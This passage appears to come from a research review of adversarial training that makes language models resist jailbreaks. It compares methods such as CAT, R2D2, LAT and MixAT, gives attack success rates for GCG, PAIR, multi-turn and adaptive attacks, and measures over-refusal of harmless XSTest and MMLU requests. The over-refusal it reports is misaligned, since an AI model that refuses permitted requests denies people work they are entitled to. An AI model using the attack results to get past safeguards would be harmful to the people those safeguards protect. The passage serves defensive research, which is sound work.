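Newer work tries to reduce computation further or make better use of the attacks. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) uses a smaller stand-in for the model to compute attacks on activations, but tests only language models that classify text. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) build on CAT and CAPO in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* by giving more weight to the harder attacked examples.

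### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal is the language-model counterpart of lost clean accuracy, and standard benchmarks can miss it. Tests such as MMLU usually present questions without chat formatting, but Xhonneux and colleagues found that a model may refuse far more often with it. With chat formatting, the original Zephyr model refused none of 5,700 MMLU questions, the CAT version refused 217, and the R2D2 version refused 308.

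One cause was that the harmful requests in the training data were mostly short commands, so the models had partly learned to refuse that style of sentence.

XSTest is a harder test of 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In the *MixAT* experiments, the original Zephyr answered 98.8% of them, the CAT version 50.8% and the R2D2 version 33.6%. Llama 3 answered 98.0% before LAT and 63.6% after, although the LAT version had answered almost every request in Sheshadri and colleagues' own test.

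### Stronger tests

*MixAT* also reports how often at least one of several attacks succeeds, a stricter measure similar to AutoAttack's for images. By this measure, attacks broke the R2D2 version of Zephyr on 77.5% of requests and the CAT version on 70%, even though GCG alone succeeded on 0% and 5%, respectively.

The paper's training method, also called MixAT, perturbs embeddings as CAT does but often starts from a reworded request. It reduced the combined success rate on Zephyr to 15% in 300 updates. Adding some GCG attacks to the training reduced the rate to 7.5% but took several times as long.

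Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, then tested similar models with an attack that none of them had been trained against. The attack uses a different type of language model to write many natural-sounding requests that fit a harmful answer. The table shows how often at least one attack succeeded against Llama 3 8B in the two papers, and how many XSTest requests the model answered.

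| Training | Attack success, *MixAT* | Attack success, Hu and colleagues | XSTest, *MixAT* | XSTest, Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 100% | 98.0% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 82.5% | 88% | 48.4% | 46.4% |
| LAT | 40% | 94% | 63.6% | 44.4% |
| MixAT with GCG | 15% | 77% | 47.6% | 45.6% |
| DAT | – | 36% | – | 46.4% |

Only figures in the same column are comparable, because the papers used different requests, attacks and scoring. The new attack accounts for most of the increase for LAT and MixAT. Against LAT, no other attack in the newer test succeeded more than 15% of the time. DAT, Hu and colleagues' own method, applies CAT to requests written in the same way as the new attack, so its lead is partly due to training on the type of attack that succeeded most often.

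*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) applied R2D2 to three small models and cut the average attack success rate from 58% to 10%, but an attack spread over several turns of conversation worked almost as well as before. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested related defences with attacks adapted to each one. These attacks succeeded 96% of the time against a defence with a reported attack success rate of 2%, and every time against Circuit Breakers, which retrains internal activations.

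### Does the length of training matter?

No published study seems to train the same language model for one, two and five epochs with everything else fixed. *MixAT* has the closest comparison, between two CAT runs on Zephyr. The full run had 760 updates, and the short one apparently had 300, the same number as MixAT training.

| Measure | Full run | Short run |
|---|---|---|
| At least one attack succeeds, HarmBench requests | 67.5% | 75.0% |
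| At least one attack succeeds, XSTest harmful requests | 50.0% | 72.5% |
| XSTest harmless requests answered | 50.0% | 45.6% |
| School science questions (ARC-Easy) | 78.2% | 81.5% |

The shorter run seems to have preserved more of the model's knowledge but given less protection. However, when the same group attacked a single CAT model three times, the combined success rates were 70%, 40% and 55%, so even the larger of the two differences in protection could be due to chance. Refusals also vary between training runs. Three MixAT runs that differed only in their random seed answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of XSTest's harmless requests.

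*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* varied the number of rounds of adversarial training. On several tasks, attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Because the attack and the training set also changed between rounds, the improvement can't be attributed to longer training alone.

The evidence on the variety of the training data is better. Hu and colleagues trained with between 1 and 16 different requests for each harmful behaviour, apparently with the same number of weight updates. Going from 1 request to 16 cut the success rate of their strongest attack from 54% to 22%. This is close to the comparison of new and repeated examples that is missing for images, and it favours new examples. However, one effective request per behaviour gave more protection than 16 ineffective ones.

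### What carries over from image classifiers

As with images, training attacks need to be updated as the model changes. When *MixAT* computed all its training attacks in advance on the original Llama 3, the combined attack success rate rose from 25% to 52.5%. Testing a model only with the attack it trained on is also as misleading for text as for images.

The perturbation budget used for image models doesn't carry over to language models. A limit of 8/255 means the same thing in every CIFAR-10 experiment, but a limit on embeddings or activations depends on the model and the layer, and has little connection to which texts an attacker may write. Sheshadri and colleagues chose their limits by trial. Hu and colleagues set no effective limit and controlled the attack only through its number of steps. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) proposes measuring how much computation an attacker needs instead.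 In its tests, increasing a model from 0.5 to 7 billion weights gave strong protection against GCG but little against an attack that needs less computation, so this measure also depends on the choice of attack.

Language models also have no equivalent of AutoAttack. *HarmBench* standardised 18 attacks, but later papers run different subsets with different settings. The same model can get very different scores. PAIR's success rate against the published R2D2 model is 7.5% in *MixAT*, while Xhonneux and colleagues' paper gives 40% in the text and 60% in a table.

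There is little evidence on whether catastrophic overfitting occurs in language models. Xhonneux and colleagues tried CAPO with a single attack step on Gemma, a model with 2 billion weights. GCG's success rate fell by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 points for the ten-step version, and the model lost slightly more of its general ability than the ten-step version did. They tested the single-step model only with GCG, which relies on the model's gradients and so could fail because of gradient masking. Detecting a collapse would have required a multi-step embedding attack throughout training and an attack that needs no gradients, such as PAIR, at the end. Their main models, trained with ten steps, showed no sign of masking, since an embedding attack with no size limit broke all of them.
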